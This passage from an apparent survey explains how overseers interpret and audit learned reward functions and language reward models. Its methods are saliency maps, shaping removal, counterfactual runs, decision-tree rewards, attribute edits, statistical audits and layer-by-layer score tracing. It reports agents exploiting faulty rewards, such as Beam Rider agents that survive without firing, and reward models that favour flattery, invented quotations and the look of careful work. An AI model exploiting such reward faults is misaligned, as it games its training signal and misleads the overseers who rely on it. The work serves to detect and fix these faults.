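| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
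| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Even with the score shown, agents trained on the learned Breakout reward earned only 39% of what the true reward produced. In Seaquest, the share was 41% with the score shown and 58% with it hidden, although hiding the score made the learned reward much noisier. An overseer who had seen only the maps would probably have trusted the Breakout reward and rejected the one for Seaquest.

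These percentages need some caution because they come without error margins and something other than the reward function must have affected the returns. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse when the score was hidden, even though the true reward doesn't depend on the display. Still, the percentages contain no evidence that the fault in the Seaquest reward did more damage than whatever was wrong with the Breakout reward. Michaud and colleagues recommend hiding the score when testing reward learning on Atari games, because otherwise a network may succeed without learning anything about the game.

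### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Some of the clutter in a learned reward may come from potential shaping, which changes the reward values but not the best policy. Jenner and Gleave proposed removing this clutter before inspecting the reward. Their program searches the rewards that shaping can produce from the learned one, chooses the easiest to read by some measure, and plots it.

Suppose a corridor has three squares, A, B and C, followed by a goal that ends the run. The reward is 1 for moving from C to the goal and 0 for every other move. Shaping this reward with a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, with γ = 0.9, changes it to 1.2 for moving from A to B, 1.1 for B to C, and 2 for C to the goal. Moving back gives −0.7 from B to A and −0.8 from C to B. These values could mislead a reader into thinking that the designer cared about every step. Adding a second shaping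 term, with a potential equal to the distance, cancels the first and restores the original reward.

To find a potential that makes the reward sparse, meaning zero on most transitions, Jenner and Gleave's program minimizes the reward's average absolute value. In the corridor, this average is 1.16 for the shaped reward and 0.2 for the original. To make the reward smooth, the program minimizes the average difference between the rewards of consecutive steps. Jenner and Gleave also tried logarithmic versions of both measures. Gradient descent adjusts the potential, which is a table of numbers in a gridworld and a small neural network in larger environments. The method works with any kind of reward model because the program only has to evaluate the learned reward.

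A low cost doesn't always mean a readable reward. In the corridor, one equivalent version gives 0 for every forward move, including the one to the goal, −0.171 for moving from B to A, and −0.19 for moving from C to B. Its average absolute value is 0.072, lower than the original's, but the goal is harder to see. Jenner and Gleave recognize that no single cost function captures readability, and suggest showing the user several versions.

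In a 10 × 10 gridworld, the researchers took a reward for reaching one corner and disguised it with shaping based on distance, reversed distance or random numbers. The search recovered something close to the original each time. It also worked on a reward for following a diagonal path, which isn't sparse. All of these tests started from a simple reward, so a simple version always existed.

Results were worse for rewards learned from simulated comparisons or demonstrations in the same gridworld. After the search, the goal was somewhat more visible in the rewards learned from comparisons, but the plots were still noisy and hard to understand. The rewards learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true one. In mountain car, where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, the search made learned rewards much simpler but again left some noise. When Jenner and Gleave added simple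 shaping to the true mountain-car reward, the search removed it completely. They conclude that the noise left in the learned rewards probably reflects real errors rather than shaping. This helps an overseer, but a noisy plot doesn't show which errors will affect an agent.

A broader search that also allowed S′-redistribution might remove more noise, and would be safe if the environment never changed. But in a new environment, the simplified reward might favour a different policy than the learned reward does, and the overseer would then predict the wrong behaviour.

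### Generating counterfactual runs

To make useful counterfactuals by hand, someone needs a good guess to test. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, automated the choice of examples. Each explanation shows a short piece of an agent's run, an alternative that starts from the same state, and the average reward per step for each. For example, a car drives straight and gets 4, while in the alternative it swerves and gets 2. A user might guess that the reward penalizes swerving or getting close to the other lane, and more pairs can help the user decide which.

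The program scores each pair on six criteria:

- Validity: the two average rewards differ widely.
- Proximity: the two runs are otherwise similar.
- Diversity: the pair differs from those the user has already seen.
- State importance: the runs separate at a point where the agent's policy strongly favours some actions over others.
- Realisticness: the alternative earns a high reward compared with the original, as a run by a trained agent probably would.
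- Sparsity: both runs are short.

These criteria conflict. Longer and less similar runs tend to have a larger difference in reward, which improves validity but worsens proximity and sparsity. The program therefore multiplies each of the six scores by an adjustable weight and adds the results.

Its more thorough search method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go. From each state in the original run, the program tries an action, continues at random until the run stops, scores the resulting pair, and uses the score to update its estimate for that action. It does this ten times before choosing each action in the alternative run, then keeps the best pair across all starting states. A faster method makes the agent deviate from the original run three times and then follow its policy. The thorough search took about 15 seconds per explanation, and the faster method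 took 5.5.

Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations in a gridworld of a burning building. The true reward was 10 for each person rescued and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. They learned a reward from 1,000 expert runs. To measure how informative the explanations were, they trained a second neural network, standing in for a human user, on 800 pairs of runs. This network received 46 handmade features, such as the number of people rescued and the distance to the extinguisher, and learned to predict the average reward of each run and the difference between the two runs in a pair.

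The neural network's predictions on new pairs had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward, so they explained at most 36% of the variation. The thorough search produced the most informative examples, and randomly generated ones were much less useful. But when a linear model replaced the neural network, correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and the faster method performed best. The best examples therefore depend on the learner, and Wehner and colleagues didn't test people. A large difference in reward helped the neural network most, while keeping the runs short didn't clearly help. They expect that people may need shorter runs, because people can compare only a few features at once.

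The correlation is also an imperfect measure of whether a user understands the objective. It is unaffected by rescaling the rewards, but it is affected by shaping. A user who knew exactly which policy the reward favoured could still score low by failing to predict its shaping.

Every example in a generated run can really happen, which is an advantage but also limits what these runs can reveal. In the gridworld of Michaud and colleagues, the goal block is missing from the picture only when the agent is covering it. A program restricted to that environment would never have produced the example that exposed the faulty rule. An overseer who expects the environment to change still needs to edit inputs by hand or generate runs in altered environments.

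### Rewards built as decision trees

Developers can choose a reward function that people can read, such as a decision tree, instead of trying to explain a neural network. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the state, such as whether the car is within 1.16 units of the goal. The results lead to an endpoint called a leaf, which gives the reward.

Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned such trees from about 600 comparisons, or roughly an hour of a person's time. Their algorithm estimates a score for each recorded run from the comparisons and divides it evenly among the run's steps. Each leaf gets the average score of the steps that fall into it. The algorithm adds questions that separate high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones, then prunes the tree to balance its fit to the comparisons against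 its size.

When the comparisons were simulated from the true reward, agents trained on the trees did as well as agents trained on the true reward in two environments and slightly worse in two others. When the comparisons came from 62 people, the method worked nearly as well in a lunar-landing game and a pendulum task, but it failed in a maze with lava and in RoboCar, where a car has to drive to a randomly placed goal.

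The RoboCar tree shows why. Its first splits were sensible and gave the highest reward near the goal. But lower splits penalized leaving a narrow horizontal corridor around the starting position and, within that corridor, rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so most successful runs in the data had gone straight to a goal on the right. Because every step of a successful run received equal credit, driving straight looked valuable in itself.

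Bewley and Lecue then compared two runs from late in training, both in the top 10% by learned reward. In one, the car went to the goal. In the other, it drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it. The learned return didn't reveal the bad run, but the difference was obvious from a list of the leaves each run had passed through.

Trees of this kind need inputs with a readable meaning, such as distances and angles. For images, *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) used trees in which each question is a small learned function of the pixels. Each question sends an input left or right with some probability. The reward is the average over all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one, so gradient descent can train the whole tree on comparisons. Developers can instead use only the most probable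 leaf to make a prediction easy to trace.

Kalra and Brown's clearest example is CartPole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The simulated judge gave 1 point for every step on which the pole was within 12° of vertical and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart went too far. Kalra and Brown learned a reward tree with three questions. Plots of those questions showed that the tree depended mainly on the pole's angle and had no clear boundary for the cart's position. Agents trained on this reward scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting position. When the cart started near the edge of the permitted range, they averaged 7.7, while agents trained on the true reward averaged 172.0.

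Kalra and Brown call this *silent misalignment*, because the agent's behaviour looks right in the usual environment even though the reward is wrong. A neural-network reward fitted to the same comparisons had the same fault, averaging 20.7 from the edge. They could see the fault in the tree before training an agent, but they found the network's fault only after training one.

They found similar faults in two Atari games by sorting game frames by how each question in the tree routed them and comparing the frames at the two extremes. In Breakout, the tree rewarded boards with missing bricks, but they saw no evidence that it detected the ball hitting a brick. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, it gave a high reward when the player was about to hit an enemy ship but 0 when the screen flashed yellow after a hit, probably because the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. Agents trained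 on this reward moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without firing. Agents trained on a neural-network reward did the same, but again that network had shown no sign of the problem before training.

### What readability costs

The loss in performance from using trees can be small, even on complex tasks. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, applied trees to simulated aircraft handling and found them "broadly competitive" with neural networks. The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough for a person to read in full. Part of the improvement over the earlier method came from choosing each tree's questions by how many comparisons they helped predict correctly, rather than by how similar the scores were within each leaf.

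Kalra and Brown's results show a larger disadvantage when the inputs are complex images. In their number gridworlds, each square displays a handwritten digit whose value is the reward. For the gridworlds and the Atari games, each cell in the table gives the result for the better of two tree designs.

| Task and measure | Tree, most probable leaf | Tree, average of leaves | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
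| CartPole, average score out of 200 | 200.0 | 190.9 | 156.3 |
| Digits 0–3, share of best possible return | 95.3% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0–9, share of best possible return | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Breakout, average of middle half of scores | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider, average of middle half of scores | 64.1 | 94.9 | 254.9 |

On the harder tasks, the version easiest to trace performs worst. Kalra and Brown suspect that using a single leaf gives the agent too little guidance while it learns. The trees also become harder to read as they grow. With ten digits and four levels of questions, Kalra and Brown could see some patterns but couldn't work out exactly how the tree sorted the images.

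In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues address the same conflict for rewards that people design. They look for a reward sparse enough to read but informative enough to speed up learning, while guaranteeing that its best policy is one the designer wants. The designer must specify acceptable policies in advance, so the method doesn't help an overseer who has to discover what an existing reward favours.

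A decision tree can also serve as a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to an existing reward to explain it. According to Michaud and colleagues, Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos fitted trees to a reward function in 2019 and measured which features mattered across all states. They also used LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, to find which features mattered in a particular state. They argued that people could trust the features as an explanation if the two rankings agreed well.

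The agent still trains on the original reward, so using a surrogate doesn't reduce its performance, but it does make the explanation less accurate. Jenner and Gleave point out that a surrogate usually isn't equivalent to the original and may therefore favour a different policy. In the gridworld with one goal block, a tree that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal would match the faulty network on every ordinary transition. An overseer who read the tree would conclude that the reward was correct and would have no reason to test a picture without a goal block.

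Kalra and Brown nevertheless suggest fitting their trees to existing neural-network rewards with known faults, to see whether the trees reveal those faults. They leave open how to extend their approach to chatbot reward models, which take text as input. With text, an overseer can't plot every state or remove a goal block from a picture, and needs other ways to vary one feature at a time.

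## Testing what a language reward model prefers

An overseer who can see only a language reward model's scores can still learn a lot about the model by choosing its inputs. The easiest test is to score every possible one-word answer to a question. Editing full responses one attribute at a time takes more work, and having a language model propose the attributes takes still more. All these tests compare scores for responses to the same prompt.

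### Scoring every one-word answer

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. A reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and one built on Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000. Both vocabularies are small enough to test every token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every token in its vocabulary. Nine of the ten ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models.

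Two of the models came from the same developer. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", with "felicity", "wonder" and "hope" close behind. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. Their lowest scores differed even more. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and to words for murder and sexual violence, while the Llama-based model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code, such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness influenced the Gemma-based model more, while training for helpfulness had more influence on the Llama-based one.

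Both models also gave very low scores to some words for groups of people, probably because such words appear mostly in unsafe responses that people rejected. "Homosexuals" came second from last in the Llama-based model's ranking, below "jihadists". A search over slightly longer answers found "Jews" among the Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest thing" question and a "worst thing" question. That answer deserves a low score on the "worst thing" question, but the low scores on both questions suggest that the model penalizes the word regardless of what the answer claims.

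Asking for the worst thing didn't just reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "depends" and "impossible". When the question was positive, the scores separated positive words from one another more sharply than they separated negative words. The "worst thing" question produced the opposite pattern on average, but in only five of the ten models. Christian and colleagues worry about this because developers usually ask people which response is better, not which is worse. The resulting reward model may be least precise about bad responses, where precision matters for safety.

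The researchers compared the models with people using 1.8 million judgements from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between a model and the website's visitors was 0.29, which means they agreed on about 65% of pairs. Between two models it was 0.55, or about 78%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but another ranked "Sports bra" first. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors may not be typical of people in general, and they saw pictures that the models didn't. The disagreement between models is harder to justify, since developers trained them all for much the same purpose.

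### Values inherited from the base model

The same developer trained the "love" and "freedom" models on the same preference data, so different human choices can't explain the contrast. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced it to the *base model*, the language model from which developers build a reward model. They asked 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative, and looked at the ranks of words that human experts had sorted into two groups. The groups were agency words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and communion words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

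On positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On negative questions, the pattern reversed. The ten top-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

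The same split appeared in Gemma and Llama before anyone had turned them into reward models. To find the words on which two language models differ most, the researchers computed

½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to a word. The first factor screens out words that neither model would say. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, the difference in logarithms is 6.9, but the product is only about 0.0000035. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.6, the difference is 1.1 and the product is 0.44. With Gemma as p and Llama as q, "Freedom" came first. "Love" came second from last, just above a formatting mark.

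Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. In a run on 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap. But that many comparisons didn't close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen, another family of language models. Another pair of reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their developers had used a training method that deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

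"Freedom" isn't a wrong answer to the question. The result matters to an overseer because nobody could have predicted it from the preference data or the annotators' instructions. Switching base models may change what the reward favours even if the developer changes nothing else.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A ranking of single words reveals little about how a model scores a paragraph. For longer responses, the overseer can change one attribute, keep everything else fixed, and measure the change in score.

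Suppose a user asks when people first landed on the Moon. The reply "In 1968" scores 1, and "In July 1969, after a four-day journey from Florida" scores 4. The longer reply is also the accurate one, so the gap of 3 points could come from its length or its accuracy. To find out, the overseer writes a short reply with the right date and a long reply with the wrong one. Here are two invented reward models that agree on the original pair:

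| Reply | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short, wrong date | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Short, right date | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Long, wrong date | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Long, right date | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In model A, the right date adds 2.5 points at either length, and the extra length adds 0.5. In model B, the right date adds 0.5 points and the extra length adds 2.5, so the long wrong reply beats the short right one by 2 points. Both models choose correctly between the original replies, and both would get full marks on a test set made of such pairs.

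Even these edits don't isolate the effect of length, because changing a text's length always changes something else too. Here, the longer replies contain an extra fact about the journey. The overseer could instead lengthen the short reply by repeating its words, but the model might reward or penalize repetition.

Writing edits by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to make them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods from 2024. In the *contrastive explanations* of Junqi Jiang, Bewley, Lecue and colleagues, a language model edits the responses along each attribute in a fixed list, such as clarity or correctness. The attributes whose edits change the reward model's choice become the explanation. A method by David Reber and colleagues deals with side effects of the rewriting, such as smoother phrasing or corrected typos. It rewrites a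 response to change the attribute, rewrites the result to change the attribute back, and compares the two rewrites. Both rewrites have these side effects, so the effects roughly cancel.

The effect of a response's attribute on its score can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested the formatting preferences of Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Across a broad mixture of prompts, turning text into a list changed the score by 0.02 on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. When users asked for a guide to an everyday task, the same change added 2.30, an effect that an overseer who ran only the broad test would have missed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2.30 corresponds to a 91% chance that people prefer the list.

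A list may well be the better format for a guide, so a change in score isn't necessarily a fault. Other effects are harder to defend. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured five strong reward models and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and biases based on the order of the answers.

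### Testing for a drop in confidence

An edit can weaken a reward model's preference without reversing it. Suppose the model scores the better of two responses 2 points higher, which gives a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.88. After someone adds typos to the prompt, the gap shrinks to 1 point and the probability falls to 0.73. The better response still scores higher, so the model's accuracy doesn't change.

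Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, turn such drops into a statistical test. They take a set of response pairs whose better member is known and apply one kind of change to every pair. The changes cover noise in the user's prompt and variations in the style of the responses. For each pair, they subtract the probability after the change from the probability before it. From the average difference, its standard deviation and the number of pairs N, they compute

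effect size = average / standard deviation

t = effect size × √N.

Reward Auditor uses a permutation test to judge whether t could have arisen by chance. If the change had no systematic effect, a drop of 0.1 on some pair would have been as likely as a rise of 0.1. So a program flips the signs of the differences at random many times and recomputes t each time. The p-value is the share of these recomputed values that are at least as large as the original t. Reward Auditor rejects a model for a scenario only if the p-value is low and the effect size exceeds a margin the user chose.

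Both conditions are necessary because the effect size doesn't show whether a drop could be luck, and with enough pairs even a trivial drop gives a low p-value. For example, if the average drop is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.15, the effect size is 0.2 for any number of pairs, but t rises from 1 with 25 pairs, which could easily be luck, to 4 with 400 pairs, which is unlikely to be.

Reward Auditor covers ten scenarios, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If a model were sound in all ten and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Zang and colleagues therefore adjust the p-values with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged scenarios. In their case studies, the test found weaknesses in reward models, and the measured risk affected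 how well language models performed after training on those rewards.

Because the effect size divides by the standard deviation, it measures how consistent a drop is more than how much damage it does. A drop of about 0.01 on every pair, with a standard deviation of 0.002, gives an effect size of 5. A change that reverses the model's judgement on 1% of pairs, from 0.95 to 0.05, and leaves the rest alone gives only 0.1. This weakness matters for agents that search for high scores, because that 1% may contain the kind of response that training will find.

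### Letting a language model propose the attributes

Someone has to choose the attributes for all of these edits. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, studies five style biases, including length and the number of paragraphs, because earlier work or its own experiments had shown that models exploit them.

Wang and colleagues use a language model to choose which attributes to test. Given a set of responses to a prompt and their scores, it proposes attributes that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. Other language models then rewrite responses to include or omit each attribute, changing as little else as possible. For each attribute, the program measures the average difference in reward between the two versions and how often a judge prefers the version with the attribute. The judge is another language model, Anthropic's Claude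 Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for people. An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the reward but the judge more often prefers the version without it. The program keeps the most promising attributes, asks a language model for variations on them, and repeats the process.

One bias in Skywork-V2-8B shows how the repetition helps find attributes that a person would be unlikely to list in advance. For prompts that asked for an opinion on politics, one of the sampled responses happened to contain a typo, so the language model proposed the attribute "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". This lowered the reward by 0.40, and a variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised the reward by 0.91. This led to triple spaces between words, which raised it by 0.41, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

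For questions about made-up events, the program found that the reward model favoured quotations attributed to a named official without any citation. The researchers suspected a broader problem, so they wrote their own attribute to cover invented details that aren't obviously false. This attribute raised the reward by 2.52, but the judge preferred it only 16% of the time. An attribute the program finds may be one case of a broader problem, which a person still has to look for.

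Seventeen candidates from 7 of 20 topics reached the final test on new prompts, and 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. Some of these ten are less clearly faults than triple spacing, such as suggesting a mental-health professional to a user whose belief in a conspiracy theory is causing distress. Five rounds of variation gave better results than proposing the same total number of candidates at once, but Wang and colleagues ran each version only once.

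RewardExplainer trains a language model, called the explainer, to describe why one particular response scored higher than another. The explainer first learns from sample explanations written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Its training then uses feedback from the reward model:

1. The explainer proposes several behaviours that might account for the gap between two responses, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".
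2. Another language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one.
3. The reward model scores the edited responses. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
4. The explainer trains on the results, so that it becomes more likely to produce explanations that pass and less likely to produce ones that don't.

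He and colleagues tested three explanations for each of 300 new pairs of responses. The table gives the share that passed in both directions when the explainer was a small model with 4 billion parameters. For the contrastive explanations, GPT-4o chose three attributes from the fixed list for each pair.

| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer before feedback | RewardExplainer after feedback |
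| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Feedback helped in every case, and with it the small explainer outperformed GPT-4o, its teacher model. In a separate test, a language model read an explanation and picked the response that fitted it better. The language model picked the response that the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3 scored higher 92% of the time with RewardExplainer's explanations and 75% with GPT-4o's.

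Even so, more than half of the explanations failed, and passing is weak evidence that any single explanation is right. If an edit moved the score up or down at random, it would pass both tests a quarter of the time. The biases that Wang and colleagues report are better supported because each is measured as an average over many prompts.

Even edits that look minimal can introduce confounds. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed behaviour is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response rambles about wings and never gives a plain answer. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raises its score from 0.30 to 3.03, but this also supplies the correct answer the response lacked. The edit to the higher-scoring response is a fairer test because it moves the correct answer to the end, and the score drops from 7.06 to 5.75.

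Another example asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The lower-scoring response gives 4 without any working, and the higher-scoring one goes through several steps to reach 24. Removing the steps lowers the second response's score by 3.6 points. The explanation correctly identifies what the reward model responded to, and an overseer who checks the arithmetic learns that the model rewarded the appearance of careful work.

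He and colleagues then combined explanations from 50 pairs to look for general faults in RM-Mistral-7B. They list six suspected faults, including rewarding responses that add padding, repeat the user's own details back, or state a precise level of confidence to seem more credible. They later used such findings to retrain the reward models.

### What these tests miss

A language model can propose far more attributes than a fixed list contains, but its proposals still depend on the responses it sees. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding artificial biases to a reward model, such as a preference for replies that open with "Sure". The language model was most likely to propose the right attribute when a good share of the sampled responses had it and a good share didn't. It usually missed attributes that almost none of the samples contained. Later rounds of variation can find attributes that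 the samples lack, as they did with triple spacing, but only from a starting point that happens to lead to them. The method is also limited by its judge, because a bad habit that the judge favours as much as the reward model does never counts as a bias.

Like best-of-N sampling, training can make rare responses common. Under the RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β = 0.1 and a habit appears in one of every 100,000 replies and raises r by 2.5, then, other things being equal, training to the optimum multiplies the habit's odds by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. Nearly every reply then has it. An overseer who sampled 1,000 replies before training would have had about a 1% chance of seeing it.

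The same formula explains why some real biases may do no harm. An advantage of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 60, so a language model that writes with triple spaces once in a billion replies would still do so only about 60 times in a billion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may therefore never learn some of the biases they found.

An overseer can also search directly for responses that score highly, whether or not any language model would write them. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues used a program that repeatedly swaps tokens in a string to raise its score. The program uses the reward model's gradients, so it needs access to the weights. For the "greatest thing" question, the best single token had scored 4.56 with the small Gemma-based model. The search found strings of two or three tokens, made of "LOVE" or "LIFE" and the asterisks that mark bold text, that scored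 above 9. Longer searches produced ungrammatical, enthusiastic strings, one ending in "Cheers friend!". A trained chatbot probably wouldn't write these strings, because training penalizes it for straying from the original model. The search can therefore show how high the reward can go without predicting what a chatbot will learn to write.

To see that, the overseer can collect new responses from the policy during training and repeat the edits on them. By then, however, the policy may already have learned to exploit the reward model's faults.

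## Tracing a reward model's score to its internal parts

An overseer who has a reward model's weights can trace each score to the parts of the network that produced it. The last step of the calculation is simple enough to write out in full, and most tracing methods start from it.

### One vector turns activations into a score

An ordinary language model ends by converting its final activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a reward model, developers replace this last step with a *linear head*, which consists of one vector w and a constant b. If h is the vector of final activations at the last token of the response, the score is

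r = w · h + b.

The dot means the head multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w and adds the results. In a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

The vector h is itself a sum. The network starts with a vector e for the token, called its embedding, and each layer adds two more vectors to the running total. One comes from the layer's attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The other comes from its MLP sublayer, a small network that processes each token separately. Writing a₁, a₂ and so on for the attention outputs and m₁, m₂ and so on for the MLP outputs gives

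h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + …

r = w · e + (w · a₁ + w · m₁) + (w · a₂ + w · m₂) + … + b.

In a 32-layer model, the score is the sum of 65 contributions and a constant. Suppose a model has one layer, vectors of two numbers, w = (2, −1) and b = 0. If the embedding is (1, 0), the attention output is (0, 1) and the MLP output is (1, −1), then h = (2, 0) and the score is 4. The embedding contributes 2, the attention output −1 and the MLP output 3.

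Real models rescale h before it reaches the head. Llama models divide it by the root mean square of its entries, which in the example is √((2² + 0²)/2), or 1.41. The score becomes 2.83 and the contributions become 1.41, −0.71 and 2.12. The contributions still add up exactly to the score for this response. But the divisor depends on every component, so deleting one changes the contributions of the others. Without the attention output, h would be (2, −1), the divisor would be 1.58, and the score would be 3.16. Subtracting the contribution of −0.71 from the original score would give 3.54 instead.

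### Heads with named dimensions

Some reward models have several named vectors in the head. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built one, ArmoRM, which predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They used datasets with a separate rating for each quality, because converting ratings to comparisons loses information. For example, a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 becomes the same training example as a pair rated 2 and 3. They kept the body of an existing reward model unchanged and fitted the 19 vectors by linear regression.

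A small second network, the gate, reads the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The score is the weighted sum

R = Σ gᵢ · (rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity),

where rᵢ is a predicted rating, gᵢ is its weight, and λᵢ sets how much of the verbosity rating to subtract. Here is an invented example with only two adjusted ratings. For a maths question, the gate gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1. Response A has ratings of 4 and 2, so it scores 3.8. Response B has 3 and 5, so it scores 3.2. Correctness puts A ahead by 0.9 and safety puts it behind by 0.3. For a prompt about explosives, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, B would win by 4.6 to 2.4.

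This accounting is exact, and both responses to a prompt get the same weights. However, a dimension's name describes only the ratings that developers used to train it. If honest answers in the data tended to have a measured tone, the honesty dimension may reward the tone. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of their dimensions correlated strongly with verbosity, so they subtract it, choosing each λᵢ to make the correlation zero across one reference dataset. A dimension could still favour long answers to coding questions and short answers to everything else, because the two effects can cancel out across the dataset.

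An overseer can read the weights but can't easily tell how the gate produced them, because the gate is a network with three hidden layers. The gate also takes only the prompt as input, so it can't give safety more weight when the answer to a harmless maths question contains dangerous advice.

Named dimensions didn't make ArmoRM less accurate. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the model that supplied its body and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The gate's weights are fixed for any one prompt, so the whole head is equivalent to a single vector, Σ gᵢ(wᵢ − λᵢw_verbosity). The sum over layers therefore works for ArmoRM too, but with a different vector for each prompt.

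### Reading a preference layer by layer

An overseer can stop the sum after any layer and apply the head to the total so far. Doing this for two responses to the same prompt gives a gap between their scores after each layer. The last gap is the model's actual preference, apart from the rescaling. If the gaps in a four-layer model are 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 4.0, the preference passes half its final size only in the last layer.

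*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a single-author paper presenting a software library of the same name, with experiments meant to validate it. Nadaf used the library to apply this method to two open models, ArmoRM and an earlier relative of Skywork-V2-8B with an ordinary head, here called Skywork. Each model processed about 695 pairs of responses from RewardBench. The table gives the average depth, as a fraction of the network, at which the gap first reached half its final size, with the standard deviation across pairs.

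| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

In Skywork, the preference appears in roughly the last tenth of the network. Earlier layers may already contain information about which response is better, but in a direction that w doesn't pick up, and later layers may then move it into one that w does. A related tool for ordinary language models, the tuned lens, deals with this by training a separate translation for each layer.

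Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its many objectives, but some of the variation may come from how the library measures depth. ArmoRM's vector changes with the prompt, so the library uses the plain average of the model's 19 vectors instead, an approximation that Nadaf acknowledges. This average rewards verbosity, which ArmoRM itself penalises, so the depths describe a score that ArmoRM never produces.

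Breaking the final gap down by sublayer gave more uniform results. In both models, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork, the MLPs just before it ranked in the top ten nearly as often. An overseer might conclude that these late sublayers determine which response scores higher, and that changing the preference requires changing them.

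### Contributions and causes

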